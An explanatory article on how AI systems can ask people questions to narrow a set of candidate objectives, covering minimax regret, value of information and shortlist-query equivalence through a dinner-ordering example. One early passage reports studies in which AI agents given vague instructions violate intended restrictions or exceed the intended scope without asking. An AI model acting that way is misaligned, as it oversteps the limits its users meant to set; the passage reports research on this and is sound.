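# Asking people questions to narrow an AI's set of candidate objectives

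## Acting when several objectives remain possible

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people questions to find out what they want, so that a computer system can make decisions for them. It grew out of decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by assigning numbers to outcomes. Artificial intelligence researchers have since applied it to programs that recommend houses and rental cars, divide computing resources between servers, and steer robots. Such a system starts with several objectives that the person might hold. If it has to act immediately, it can guard against doing badly under any of them, usually by choosing a safe but rather mediocre action. If it has time to ask a question or two, the answers rule out some of the objectives or make them less likely, which lets the system choose a better action.

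### Where the uncertainty comes from

A reward function expresses an objective by assigning a number to each outcome or step. For one-off choices, such as which car to rent, it is usually called a utility function. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. Once a system has a reward function, finding a good policy is a computational problem. Getting the right reward function is harder, because people's actions and statements tend to fit more than one reward function.

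Inverse reinforcement learning methods use a person's observed behaviour to infer a reward function under which those actions were the best available. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons for this. First, a reward function that gives every state the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observations. Second, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no decision, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two reward functions that would favour different actions in another environment. The second kind of ambiguity is harmless, but the third can do a lot of harm. Amin and Singh show that observing the same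 person in additional, well-chosen environments can distinguish between such reward functions.

A designer can also write the reward function down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who does this for a robot that she expects to encounter only grass and dirt. Her function rewards reaching a target quickly and penalises driving on grass. It doesn't mention lava, because there was none where she tested the robot. Where there is no lava, a function that penalises it and one that ignores it produce the same driving, so a successful test can't distinguish between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat Alice's function as a proxy reward, which works where she tested it but may differ from what she wants.

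The same thing happens with more ordinary wishes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She tells her program to penalise price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to mention overnight flights because the program had never wrongly chosen one, and the next time it shops, it buys one.

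Plain-language instructions also leave gaps of this kind, and current AI agents often proceed without resolving them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and created versions in which the goal, background information or restrictions were vague or missing. They tested 20 pairings of a language model with a harness (the software that feeds the model its context and operates its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the restrictions were unclear, agents finished the task only 2.1 percentage points less often than with full instructions, but they stayed within the intended restrictions 73.0 points less often. Part of that drop arises because agents were scored against rules they had not been given, though they were free to ask. Based on the requests the agents did make, Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers could help them complete unfinished tasks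 but would not prevent most of the violations, presumably because an agent that doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that coding agents given harmless but incomplete instructions act on the wrong target or exceed the intended scope. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) find that language models often commit to one reading of a vague request. They also find that prompting alone does not fix this, because the models then ask about everything or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

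The candidate set contains every objective still possible given what the person has said and done. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it the "feasible set" and show how each piece of evidence defines one. A demonstration by a perfect expert leaves the reward functions under which no policy beats the expert's. A statement that one path is no better than another leaves those under which the first path collects no more reward than the second. Several pieces of evidence together leave the reward functions that fit all of them. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods then pick an arbitrary reward function from this overlap and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much worse the result could be if it isn't. Another common response, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability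 in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, is to add assumptions until only one reward function fits, though those assumptions may be false.

### Choosing without asking

Suppose an assistant program has to order dinner for a guest. The kitchen offers peanut noodles, peanut curry and plain rice. The candidate set holds four utility functions: the guest likes noodles best (u1), likes curry best (u2), likes both equally (u3), or has a peanut allergy (u4).

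| Dish | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Lowest value | Average | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut noodles | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6.75 | 8 |
| Peanut curry | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6.75 | 8 |
| Plain rice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 4 |

The last column rests on regret, which measures how much worse a choice is than the best choice under one given objective. For a choice x and a utility function u,

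R(x, u) = max over x′ of [u(x′) − u(x)].

If the assistant orders noodles, the regret is 0 under u1, 2 under u2 (curry would have been worth 10), 0 under u3 and 8 under u4. The maximum regret of a choice is the largest of these numbers over the candidate set U:

MR(x, U) = max over u in U of R(x, u).

For noodles and for curry that is 8. For rice it is 4, since rice falls 4 short under u1 and u2, 3 short under u3, and is the best dish under u4. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any available choice achieves,

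MMR(U) = min over x of MR(x, U),

and the name also serves for the rule of making that choice. Here the minimax regret is 4 and the rule picks rice. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, describe it as a game against an adversary. The system picks a dish, and the adversary then picks whichever utility function in U makes that dish look worst against the alternatives.

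An older way to be careful, maximin, looks at values instead of losses. It picks the choice whose lowest value across the candidate set is highest:

max over x of [min over u in U of u(x)].

The lowest value of rice is 6 and that of both peanut dishes is 0, so maximin also picks rice.

An assistant that considers the four candidates equally likely and maximizes the average score orders noodles or curry instead. These beat rice by only a quarter of a point, and a small change in the probabilities can reverse the choice. If the allergy has probability p and the other three candidates share the rest equally, the peanut dishes average 9 − 9p and rice averages 6 + 2p, so rice is better once p exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. Few people could justify choosing 25% over 28% as the chance that an unknown guest has an allergy. The cautious rules don't depend on these probabilities, but they order rice even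 when the allergy is a one-in-a-million possibility, as long as it stays in the set.

(If the assistant may roll dice, it can bring the worst case down further. Ordering rice with probability 7/11 and each peanut dish with probability 2/11 gives an expected regret of at most 32/11, about 2.9, under every candidate. An allergic guest might not take much comfort from that.)

In tasks with several steps, the AI chooses among policies instead of dishes. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. If r lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy is worth r·f, the sum of the products, and its regret is the largest value of r·g − r·f over all policies g. Maximum regret and minimax regret are defined as before, except that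 the candidate set contains reward functions instead of utility functions.

Lists of rewards get long, so designers often describe an outcome by a few features, such as the time spent on grass or the distance to the target, and multiply each by a number. These numbers are the feature weights. With features φ and weights w, the reward is w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, and a set of candidate objectives becomes a set of weight vectors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample W of such vectors, all compatible with what Alice wrote and where she tested it, and let the robot choose the path ξ that solves

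max over ξ of [min over w in W of w·φ(ξ)].

This is maximin again. Some vectors in the sample penalise lava heavily, so any path across lava has a terrible worst case and the robot drives round it. In simulated maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way ran into lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. But the minimum ignores possible gains, so the robot also avoids an unfamiliar patch of ground that might be lava, even if it might instead be a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving it. The dinner assistant has the same problem, since its safe order leaves the guest 3 or 4 points worse off in three cases out of four.

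The rule also affects how cautious the system is. Regan and Boutilier find maximin too conservative because it optimises against the worst reward function even where no policy could do well. If the dinner example had a fifth candidate, under which the guest has a heavy cold and every dish is worth 0, all three dishes would have a lowest value of 0 and maximin could no longer separate them. Each dish's maximum regret would stay the same, because nothing is lost by picking any of three equally worthless dishes, so minimax regret would still select rice.

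Maximin's choice also depends on where the zero point of each feature lies, an odder defect that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in their appendix. If one of two actions has the value zero on every feature, it is worth exactly 0 under all weights, so the robot picks it unless the other action is better under every candidate objective. Any sensible use of maximin therefore needs a reference point, and of the three they tried, the average features from the training environment worked best. Regret compares two values under the same objective, so a shift of the zero point cancels out.

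The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret without endorsing it, and it has had critics ever since. Some object that adding an option can change the decision even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose the kitchen adds a peanut dessert worth 18 under u1 and 0 under the other three. The maximum regret of rice rises to 12 and that of curry to 10, while noodles stays at 8 and the dessert itself has 10. The assistant therefore switches from rice to noodles because of a dessert it doesn't choose. Bayesians object that a decision maker might as well assign probabilities to the candidates and maximise the average utility. Boutilier and colleagues reply that sensible probabilities over the utility functions of a whole population of users are hard to obtain, while upper and lower limits are easier to obtain and to compute with. They add that a good average is little comfort to someone whose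 own result was bad, and cite procurement clients who wanted a guarantee on how much money they might be losing by not making the best choice. Their reply doesn't resolve the problem in the dessert example, which remains a serious one for the rule. That problem matters less if the system can keep asking questions, because maximum regret then serves mainly as a measure of how much is still at stake.

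### Asking, and cutting the set

Lazzati and Metelli make this use of the worst case explicit. If even the most careful choice could lose too much, the evidence is too thin for the task at hand, and the system has to collect more or settle for a weaker guarantee. A query is a question put to the person whose answer bears on which candidates remain possible or likely. Elicitation repeats one loop:

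1. Hold a candidate set, with or without probabilities attached.
2. Choose a query.
3. Receive the answer.
4. Cut the candidates that the answer contradicts, or reweight them all.
5. Work out the best choice again. If it is good enough, act; if not, go back to step 2.

Boutilier and colleagues define "good enough" as minimax regret below a threshold. The threshold can be zero, so that the system keeps asking until it can prove its choice is the best one, or it can be set where another question would burden the person more than the answer could help. The set rarely has to shrink to a single objective. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that several reward functions may remain as long as they all lead to the same outcome. For instance, if only u1 and u3 are left, noodles are a best dish under both, so the order doesn't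 depend on which one is true.

Cutting has a simple geometry when utility is linear in the features. Let x and y now stand for the feature lists of two options, so that their utilities are w·x and w·y. A person who prefers x to y has told the system that w·x ≥ w·y, which is the same as

w·(x − y) ≥ 0.

The weight vectors for which w·(x − y) = 0 form a plane through the origin at right angles to x − y (or the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more than three features). The answer rules out the weights on one side of this plane.

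The dinner fits this picture if each dish has its own feature. Noodles are (1, 0, 0), curry is (0, 1, 0) and rice is (0, 0, 1), and the weights are the values in the table: (10, 8, 6) for u1, and so on up to (0, 0, 8) for u4. The guest says they would rather have noodles than rice, so x − y is (1, 0, −1), and w·(x − y) is 4 for u1, 2 for u2, 3 for u3 and −8 for u4. The plane separates u4 from the other three candidates, so u4 drops out.

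After several comparisons, the candidate set is a region with flat sides. Amin and Singh get the same kind of region from demonstrations, because seeing someone follow an optimal policy also imposes linear inequalities on the rewards. Flat sides make computation easier. For example, Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, find the minimax-regret decision by solving one linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation, for each ordered pair of options.

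Besides asking someone to compare two outcomes, a system can use a bound query, which asks whether a single reward or utility is above some number, for example whether rice is worth at least 7. People are bad at judging such numbers, so the query can instead offer a choice between rice for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best possible meal and a 30% chance of the worst. In the method of Mindermann and colleagues, the designer chooses among several complete reward functions by looking at what the system would do under each. A system can also ask an open question in ordinary language, such as "Is there anything you can't eat?", as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), but it must then work out which candidate objectives the reply excludes.

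A system that keeps probabilities reweights instead of cutting. It needs an answer model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the person's true objective, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(u | answer) ∝ P(answer | u) × P(u).

Scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior. If the guest always answers truthfully, the reply "noodles rather than rice" has probability 1 under u1, u2 and u3 and probability 0 under u4. Equal starting probabilities of 1/4 become 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so here reweighting and cutting both remove u4. The two peanut dishes now average 9 and rice averages 6.

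With truthful answers, a question can never make minimax regret worse. Wang and Boutilier state this in a footnote, and the proof takes two steps. An answer only removes candidates, so the new set U′ lies inside the old set U. For any fixed dish, the largest regret over U′ cannot exceed the largest regret over U, because it is a maximum over fewer numbers. If that holds for every dish, it also holds for the dish with the smallest maximum, and so

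MMR(U′) ≤ MMR(U).

In the example, removing u4 lowers the maximum regret of noodles and curry from 8 to 2 and leaves rice's at 4, so minimax regret falls from 4 to 2. Removing only u3 would have left minimax regret at 4. A useless answer wastes the guest's time but does not raise minimax regret.

A true answer can nevertheless increase the loss that the person actually suffers. Suppose there are two dishes, A and B, and three candidate objectives: A is better by 1 under the first, B is better by 5 under the second, and A is better by 9 under the third. The maximum regret is 5 for A and 9 for B, so the system orders A. A truthful answer then removes the third candidate, which lowers B's maximum regret to 1, and the system switches to B. If the first candidate is the true objective, the answer has reduced the worst-case regret from 5 to 1 but raised the actual loss from 0 to 1. False answers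 are more dangerous because they can remove the true objective. If the assistant mishears an allergic guest and strikes out u4, its calculated minimax regret still falls to 2, but the dinner it orders has an actual regret of 8.

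## How to measure what a question is worth

Suppose the dinner assistant has time to ask one question before it orders. It is choosing between two:

- Question X: "Are the noodles as good as any dish for you?"
- Question Y: "Noodles or plain rice?"

Guests who like noodles best (u1) or like both peanut dishes equally (u3) answer yes to X, while those who prefer curry (u2) or have a peanut allergy (u4) answer no. Either answer cuts the candidate set from four to two. When asked Y, the allergic guest picks rice and everyone else picks noodles. Y therefore usually cuts the set only from four to three, but if the guest picks rice, a single candidate remains.

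A system can judge a question by how much the answer reveals about the person's objective, how much it improves the average result, or how much it lowers the worst possible loss. In the dinner example, these measures rank the questions differently, because the assistant learns more from X but Y leads to better dinners.

### Information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

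H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. A question's information gain is the average amount by which its answer reduces the entropy. Question X always leaves two equally likely candidates, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so its information gain is 1 bit. Question Y has a 3/4 chance of leaving three candidates (1.58 bits) and a 1/4 chance of leaving one (0 bits). The average remaining entropy is 1.19 bits, so its information gain is 0.81 bits.

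One can also work out the same quantity from the answers, which is easier when there are thousands of candidates and only two or three possible answers:

IG(q) = H(answer) − Σ over u of P(u) × H(answer | u).

H(answer) is the entropy of the system's prediction of the answer before it asks, and H(answer | u) is the entropy that would remain if the system knew that u was the true objective. For X and Y, a truthful guest's objective determines the answer, so the sum is zero. The information gain is therefore the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit for the even split of X and 0.81 bits for the 3/4 to 1/4 split of Y.

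The subtraction matters when people answer partly at random. Suppose the assistant asks "Noodles or curry?" and guests with no preference toss a coin, either because they like both dishes equally or because they are allergic to both. The answers split fifty-fifty, so their entropy is 1 bit. But half of the guests are tossing a coin, so the average entropy given the objective is 0.5 bits, and the assistant gains only 0.5 bits from the question. If every guest tossed a coin, it would gain nothing.

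A system can compute information gain without knowing which choices are open to it or how bad a wrong choice would be. This makes the measure easy to apply, but it can lead the system to ask questions that have little bearing on its decision.

### Expected value of information

Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that the value of information to a decision maker depends on what is at stake as well as on probabilities. He measured this value by how much the information raises the decision maker's expected profit. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr applied this idea to preference elicitation in 2000. According to Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), their system assigns probabilities to the utility functions a person might have, updates them after each answer, and always asks the single question with the greatest expected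 value of information.

Let EU(x) be the average utility of choice x under the current probabilities, and EU(x | r) its average under the posterior after answer r. Then

EVOI(q) = Σ over r of P(r) × [max over x of EU(x | r)] − max over x of EU(x).

Without a question, the best average on the menu is 6.75, from either noodles or curry. After a yes to X, only u1 and u3 remain and noodles average 9.5. After a no, u2 and u4 remain, and rice averages 7 against 5 for curry and 4 for noodles. Each answer has probability 1/2, so the dinner is worth 8.25 on average and

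EVOI(X) = 8.25 − 6.75 = 1.5.

If the guest answers "noodles" to Y, noodles and curry both average 9. If the guest answers "rice", the assistant orders rice, worth 8. The average is 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 8 = 8.75, so

EVOI(Y) = 8.75 − 6.75 = 2.0.

An assistant that knew every guest's tastes would average 9.25 points, so asking questions can add at most 2.5 points, and Y alone adds 2.

The expected value of information cannot be negative if the probabilities and the answer model are right. The assistant can ignore the answer and keep its original order, so it changes the order only when the new dish has a higher average value. Individual guests can still do worse by answering truthfully, as they can under minimax regret. For example, a curry lover who answers no to X gets rice, worth 6, instead of noodles, worth 8.

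This measure uses the same units as the dinner itself, so the assistant can weigh a question's value against the trouble of asking it. Boutilier assigns a number to that trouble and counts a question as worthwhile only if its value is higher. If a question annoys the guest as much as losing 1.8 points of dinner, Y is still worth asking and X is not. Unlike information gain, this measure requires assumptions about how the scales of different utility functions compare, because it averages across them. Boutilier warns about this in a footnote. A score of 10 from a noodle lover has to mean about as much satisfaction as a 10 from a curry lover.

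### Worst-case value

A system without probabilities can judge a question by its least helpful answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, compute the minimax regret that would remain after each possible answer and take the largest of these numbers. If U_r is the candidate set left by answer r, the worst-case value of a question is the present minimax regret minus that largest number:

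WV(q) = MMR(U) − max over r of MMR(U_r).

The minimax regret of the dinner is currently 4. A yes to X lowers it to 0, because noodles are a best dish under both u1 and u3. A no leaves u2 and u4. Either peanut dish could then still lose 8 points if the guest is allergic, and rice could lose 4 if the guest loves curry, so minimax regret stays at 4. X therefore guarantees no improvement. With Y, the answer "rice" lowers minimax regret to 0 and the answer "noodles" lowers it to 2, as in the previous section. The worst-case value of Y is therefore 2, the drop from 4 to 2.

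Maximin also favours Y here. The assistant can currently guarantee a score of at least 6. That minimum stays at 6 after a no to X, but rises to 8 after either answer to Y. Viappiani and Boutilier point out, however, that maximin is often unhelpful for choosing questions because no single question can raise the guaranteed minimum. All questions then look equally worthless, and the system has to break the tie by some other rule.

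| Measure | Before asking | Question X | Question Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | – | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Expected value of information | – | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Largest minimax regret after any answer | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Lowest maximin value after any answer | 6 | 6 | 8 |

### Why the more informative question helps less

An assistant that chooses by average score and has asked nothing might as well order noodles. It still orders noodles after a yes to X or "noodles" in reply to Y, so a question helps only when the answer makes it switch to rice. Guests answer no to X half the time, and switching then gains 3 points on average, because an allergic guest gains 8 and a curry lover loses 2. Guests answer "rice" to Y a quarter of the time, and only allergic guests do, so switching then always gains 8. X is therefore worth half of 3, or 1.5 points, and Y is worth a quarter of 8, or 2 points.

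X groups curry lovers with allergic guests, but for ordering dinner, curry lovers belong with noodle lovers, because noodles suit them fairly well and the allergy is what matters. Information gain doesn't capture this, because any question that splits four equally likely candidates evenly gains 1 bit, whether or not the candidates it separates call for different orders.

Boutilier and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger problems. Their halve-largest-gap strategy reduces uncertainty evenly over the whole space of utilities and has the best theoretical guarantees of those they tried. Their current-solution strategy concentrates on the utilities of the current minimax-regret choice and the alternative that makes it look worst. This strategy worked much better in practice, reducing minimax regret with fewer questions. In the dinner example, the current choice is rice, and noodles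 are one of the alternatives that make rice look worst. Comparing the two gives question Y.

Information gain has some advantages when the decision is uncertain. Suppose the kitchen runs out of rice after the guest has answered. The answer to Y is now worthless, since noodles and curry are equally good on average whichever answer the guest gave. The answer to X still raises the average from 6.75 to 7.25, because the assistant can use it to choose between noodles and curry. A system that will make many different decisions for the same person, and doesn't yet know which, therefore has a reason to learn about the person's objective in general.

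The ranking of X and Y by expected value also depends on the probabilities. If the allergy has probability p and the other three candidates share the rest equally, Y has the higher expected value only when p exceeds 1/13, or about 8%. At a probability of 1%, X is worth 0.66 points and Y only 0.08, because the assistant would nearly always hear "noodles" and order what it would have ordered anyway. Y has the higher worst-case value as long as the allergy is possible, however unlikely. So someone who rejects minimax regret for ordering dinner because it gives remote possibilities too much weight should reject the worst-case value of a question for the same reason.

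### The best shortlist is also a best question

Shopping sites often show a customer several products at once. The customer may buy one, or may click on the most appealing one and look at further suggestions. A list is good for buying from if it contains something the customer will like, and good for improving later suggestions if the customer's choice reveals a lot about their preferences. These aims seem to conflict, and computer scientists call this kind of conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

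A choice query shows a person k options and asks which one they like best. A recommendation set, or shortlist, also contains k options, but the person takes the one they pick. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed that, under very general assumptions, the best shortlist of k options is also a myopically best choice query of k options when a system maximises expected utility. "Myopically" means that the system values each question as if it were the last one before the decision. In this sense, recommending good options does not conflict with asking a useful question. Their 2020 paper proves the same result for minimax regret.

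To state this exactly, one has to define the value of a shortlist. With truthful choices and known probabilities, a shortlist S is worth the average utility of whichever option the person picks:

EUS(S) = Σ over u of P(u) × [max over x in S of u(x)].

The regret version is setwise regret. An adversary first chooses the utility function, and the person then picks the best option on the list. Setwise regret is the largest amount by which that option can fall short of the best option available anywhere:

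SMR(S, U) = max over u in U of [max over x′ of u(x′) − max over x in S of u(x)].

For the list of noodles and rice, the guests pick dishes worth 10, 8, 9 and 8, an average of 8.75. Only the curry lover misses out on anything, and the loss is 2 points, so the setwise regret is 2. These are exactly the numbers for Y as a question: an average of 8.75 after the answer, and a largest remaining minimax regret of 2. The menu allows two other pairs. (For noodles and curry, the table assumes that guests with no preference toss a coin.)

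| Pair | Average as a shortlist | Average after the question | Setwise regret | Largest minimax regret after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles, rice | 8.75 | 8.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Curry, rice | 8.75 | 8.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Noodles, curry | 7.25 | 7.25 | 8 | 4 |

The pair of noodles and rice ties with the pair of curry and rice for the best shortlist and, as the theorem requires, for the best question. The pair of noodles and curry does worst in every column, even though those two dishes have the highest individual averages. Viappiani and Boutilier stress this weakness of "top-k" lists, which show the k highest-scoring options. Such options tend to be good or bad for the same people.

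The proof compares any question with a shortlist built from it. For a choice query S with options x₁ to x_k, the shortlist replaces each option with the choice that would be best if the person picked that option and the candidates were updated accordingly. Viappiani and Boutilier call this shortlist T(S).

If the system asks S and then decides, the person always gets an option from the list T(S), but the system has to guess which one they would prefer. If the system hands over T(S) instead, the person picks from the same list without any guessing, so they do at least as well under every utility function. T(S) is therefore worth at least as much when used as a shortlist as S is when used as a question. Any list is also worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a shortlist, because after hearing the person's pick, the system can choose that option or one with a higher average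 utility.

Suppose some question Q were worth more than the best shortlist, S*, used as a question. Then Q would also be worth more than S* used as a shortlist. But T(Q) used as a shortlist is worth at least as much as Q, so it would be a better shortlist than S*, which contradicts the choice of S* as the best. The proof for regret is the same, except that it uses the largest possible loss instead of the average.

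This argument holds even if the original question isn't a choice between dishes, so the assistant can apply the replacement step to X. It would order noodles after a yes and rice after a no. Offering the guest those two dishes directly is question Y. Only the curry lover fares differently, getting rice after X but picking noodles when asked Y. That adds 2 points with probability 1/4, which is the full difference between 8.25 and 8.75. It also follows that no yes-or-no question about the dinner can be worth more than Y.

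Behavioural scientists often object to questions about products that don't exist, because people find them hard to answer. Viappiani and Boutilier show that a system loses nothing by avoiding such questions, because the replacement step turns any choice query with an imaginary option into one with only real options that is at least as good.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a best question can be a poor shortlist. In an example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from Price and Messinger, a shop sells four laptops and has two kinds of customer. Video editors care only about processor speed, and travellers care only about battery life. Two of the laptops are extreme, each perfect on a different feature and nearly useless on the other. The other two are moderate, each scoring 0.6 on a different feature and 0.5 on the other. Any pair makes a perfect question, because the customer's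 choice reveals which kind of customer they are. As shortlists, the two extreme laptops are worth 1.0 and the two moderate ones only 0.6, even though each moderate laptop has a higher average score than either extreme one.

Another of their examples has five products, each with scores on two features, and a customer whose relative weighting of the features is unknown. The product with the smallest maximum regret, 0.5, is mediocre on both features, and every pair that includes it has a setwise regret of at least 0.45. The best pair has a setwise regret of 0.07, even though its two products have maximum regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 on their own, because each is a good choice under the weightings that make the other a bad one.

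### Finding the question quickly

The theorem also saves computation. A system evaluating a list as a question has to update its beliefs for every possible answer and then search the whole catalogue for the best choice each time. If it evaluates the list as a shortlist instead, it only has to work out which listed option scores highest under each utility function. With n options in the catalogue, an exact search for the best question of size k takes time roughly proportional to n^(k+1), while a search for the best shortlist takes time proportional to n^k. Even that is slow for large catalogues, since 506 items form 127,765 possible pairs and over 21 million possible triples.

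Query iteration avoids the exhaustive search. It starts from some list of k options, applies the replacement step T, and repeats until the list stops improving. Each round takes time proportional to n. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, give these running times for choosing one question with the expected-utility version:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
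|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation of questions | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact evaluation of shortlists | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy construction of a shortlist | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Two weeks is about 24 million times as long as a twentieth of a second, but the exact ratio deserves little weight. The 2011 paper does not give the number of options per question behind these timings. In Viappiani and Boutilier's 2020 experiments, finding the exact best shortlist of two from 506 items took only 41 seconds, while query iteration took about 0.01 seconds. On the same data, the exact regret calculation for pairs took 277 seconds, while query iteration took 2.8 seconds.

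Query iteration can also miss the best list. If the dinner assistant starts with noodles and curry and assumes that guests with no preference toss a coin, noodles remain the best order after the answer "noodles" and curry remains the best order after "curry". The replacement step therefore returns the same pair, and the assistant keeps a question worth 0.5 points when one worth 2.0 was available. The starting list therefore matters. One method that Viappiani and Boutilier recommend starts with the option that has the highest average, then draws utility functions at random and adds the best option under each, provided it beats everything already on the list. They prove that with truthful answers this never ends in a worthless question. In the dinner example, it would still start from noodles and curry about half the time.

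The greedy method in the table builds a shortlist by repeatedly adding the option that raises its value most. For the dinner, it would take noodles first (or curry, which ties) and then rice, which gives a best pair. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, with truthful answers, a greedy pair achieves at least 75% of the best possible value, and that the guarantee never drops below 63% for longer lists. These percentages apply to the total value of the decision, not to the improvement from asking, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For the dinner, 75% of the best possible value of 8.75 is about 6.6, which is less than the 6.75 the assistant can get without asking anything.

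In simulations, the methods did much better than these guarantees. Viappiani and Boutilier tested them on a database of 187 student rental flats, using simulated users with randomly drawn utility functions. With two flats per question and truthful answers, greedy selection found the best flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions, almost as fast as exact optimisation. In a separate test of the regret methods with three flats per question, minimax regret reached zero after about 35 questions, though the system was already recommending the best flat after about 25. Asking users to choose among the three flats with the smallest individual maximum regrets took about 50 questions, and for the first 35 it did no better than picking flats at random. In the expected-utility tests, the simulated users came from exactly the distribution the system assumed, an advantage a real system would not have.

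### Errors and later questions

The exact theorem assumes truthful answers, and its regret version depends entirely on this assumption. The expected-utility version tolerates some errors. If people pick each wrong option with the same small probability, the best shortlist of at most k options is still a best question of at most k options. The limit is "at most k" rather than "exactly k" because a longer list gives people more chances to make a mistake, so adding a poor option can lower the question's value. Errors also make questions less valuable. If the dinner guest answers wrongly one time in ten, the expected value of Y falls from 2.0 to about 1.6.

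The logistic model of how people answer is more realistic. In it, people rarely confuse options that differ a lot in utility but often confuse similar ones. The probability of picking option x is proportional to e^(γu(x)), so a larger γ means fewer mistakes. Under this model, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best two-option shortlist is worth at most 0.279/γ less than the best two-option question. They argue that this difference is small, since a person choosing between two options whose utilities differ by this much would pick the worse one 43% of the time.

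The loss from using the best shortlist as the question can be large compared with what a question is worth. With very heavy noise (γ = 1) in the example with five products, the best shortlist and the best question are different pairs. The best question has an expected value of 0.020, while the best shortlist, used as a question, has only 0.005. The gap of 0.015 is well within the limit of 0.279, yet the system loses three quarters of the benefit of asking. With milder noise (γ = 10), the best shortlist was again a best question.

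The other limitation is that each of these values counts only the effect of the next question. Boutilier points out that sometimes no single answer could change the decision, although two answers together could. Every question then has an expected value of zero, and a system that relies on this measure never asks any. The dinner assistant doesn't have this problem, since X and Y each have some value alone and asking both would gain the full 2.5 points. Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole sequence of questions in advance, taking into account what later answers could add. Viappiani and Boutilier agree that this is better in principle but consider it impractical for all but trivial problems, which is why most systems choose their questions one at a time.

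## Asking about rewards to reduce the largest possible regret

A system more often starts with a range for each number in the objective than with a list of four candidates. Suppose the dinner assistant's only information is that noodles and curry are each worth between 0 and 10 to the guest, and rice between 6 and 8. Its candidate set then contains every combination of values within these ranges, which form a three-dimensional box with one dimension per dish. The box includes all four of the earlier utility functions, along with stranger ones, such as one in which noodles are worth 10 and curry 0.

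The largest possible regret is easy to compute in a box, because it occurs when the chosen dish has its lowest value and the best alternative has its highest. Ordering rice could lose 10 − 6 = 4 points. Ordering noodles or curry could lose 10, since either might be worth 0 while the other is worth 10. Minimax regret is therefore 4, as before, and the assistant will order rice unless it can ask something first.

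### Where to cut a range

Either answer to a bound query, such as "Are the noodles worth at least b?", cuts the range for that dish at b. The assistant must choose both a dish and a number, so it has infinitely many possible questions, but Wang and Boutilier found an efficient way to search them. As b rises, the minimax regret after a "yes" never increases, and the minimax regret after a "no" never decreases. Both change along straight line segments, so a program can calculate the best b for each dish exactly.

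The best question also depends on how the system scores the two possible answers. If the assistant scores questions by their worst-case value, defined in the previous section, every bound query about the dinner scores zero. If it asks whether noodles are worth at least 8 and the answer is "no", curry could still be worth 10, so choosing rice could still lose 4. If it asks whether rice is worth at least 7 and the answer is "no", rice could still be worth only 6. The assistant therefore stops asking while minimax regret is still 4.

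Wang and Boutilier also tried a plain average of the improvements from "yes" and "no". This leads the assistant to ask "Are the noodles worth a full 10?", because a "yes" would reduce minimax regret from 4 to 0. But the guest will almost certainly say no, which leaves the ranges unchanged, so the assistant asks the same question again.

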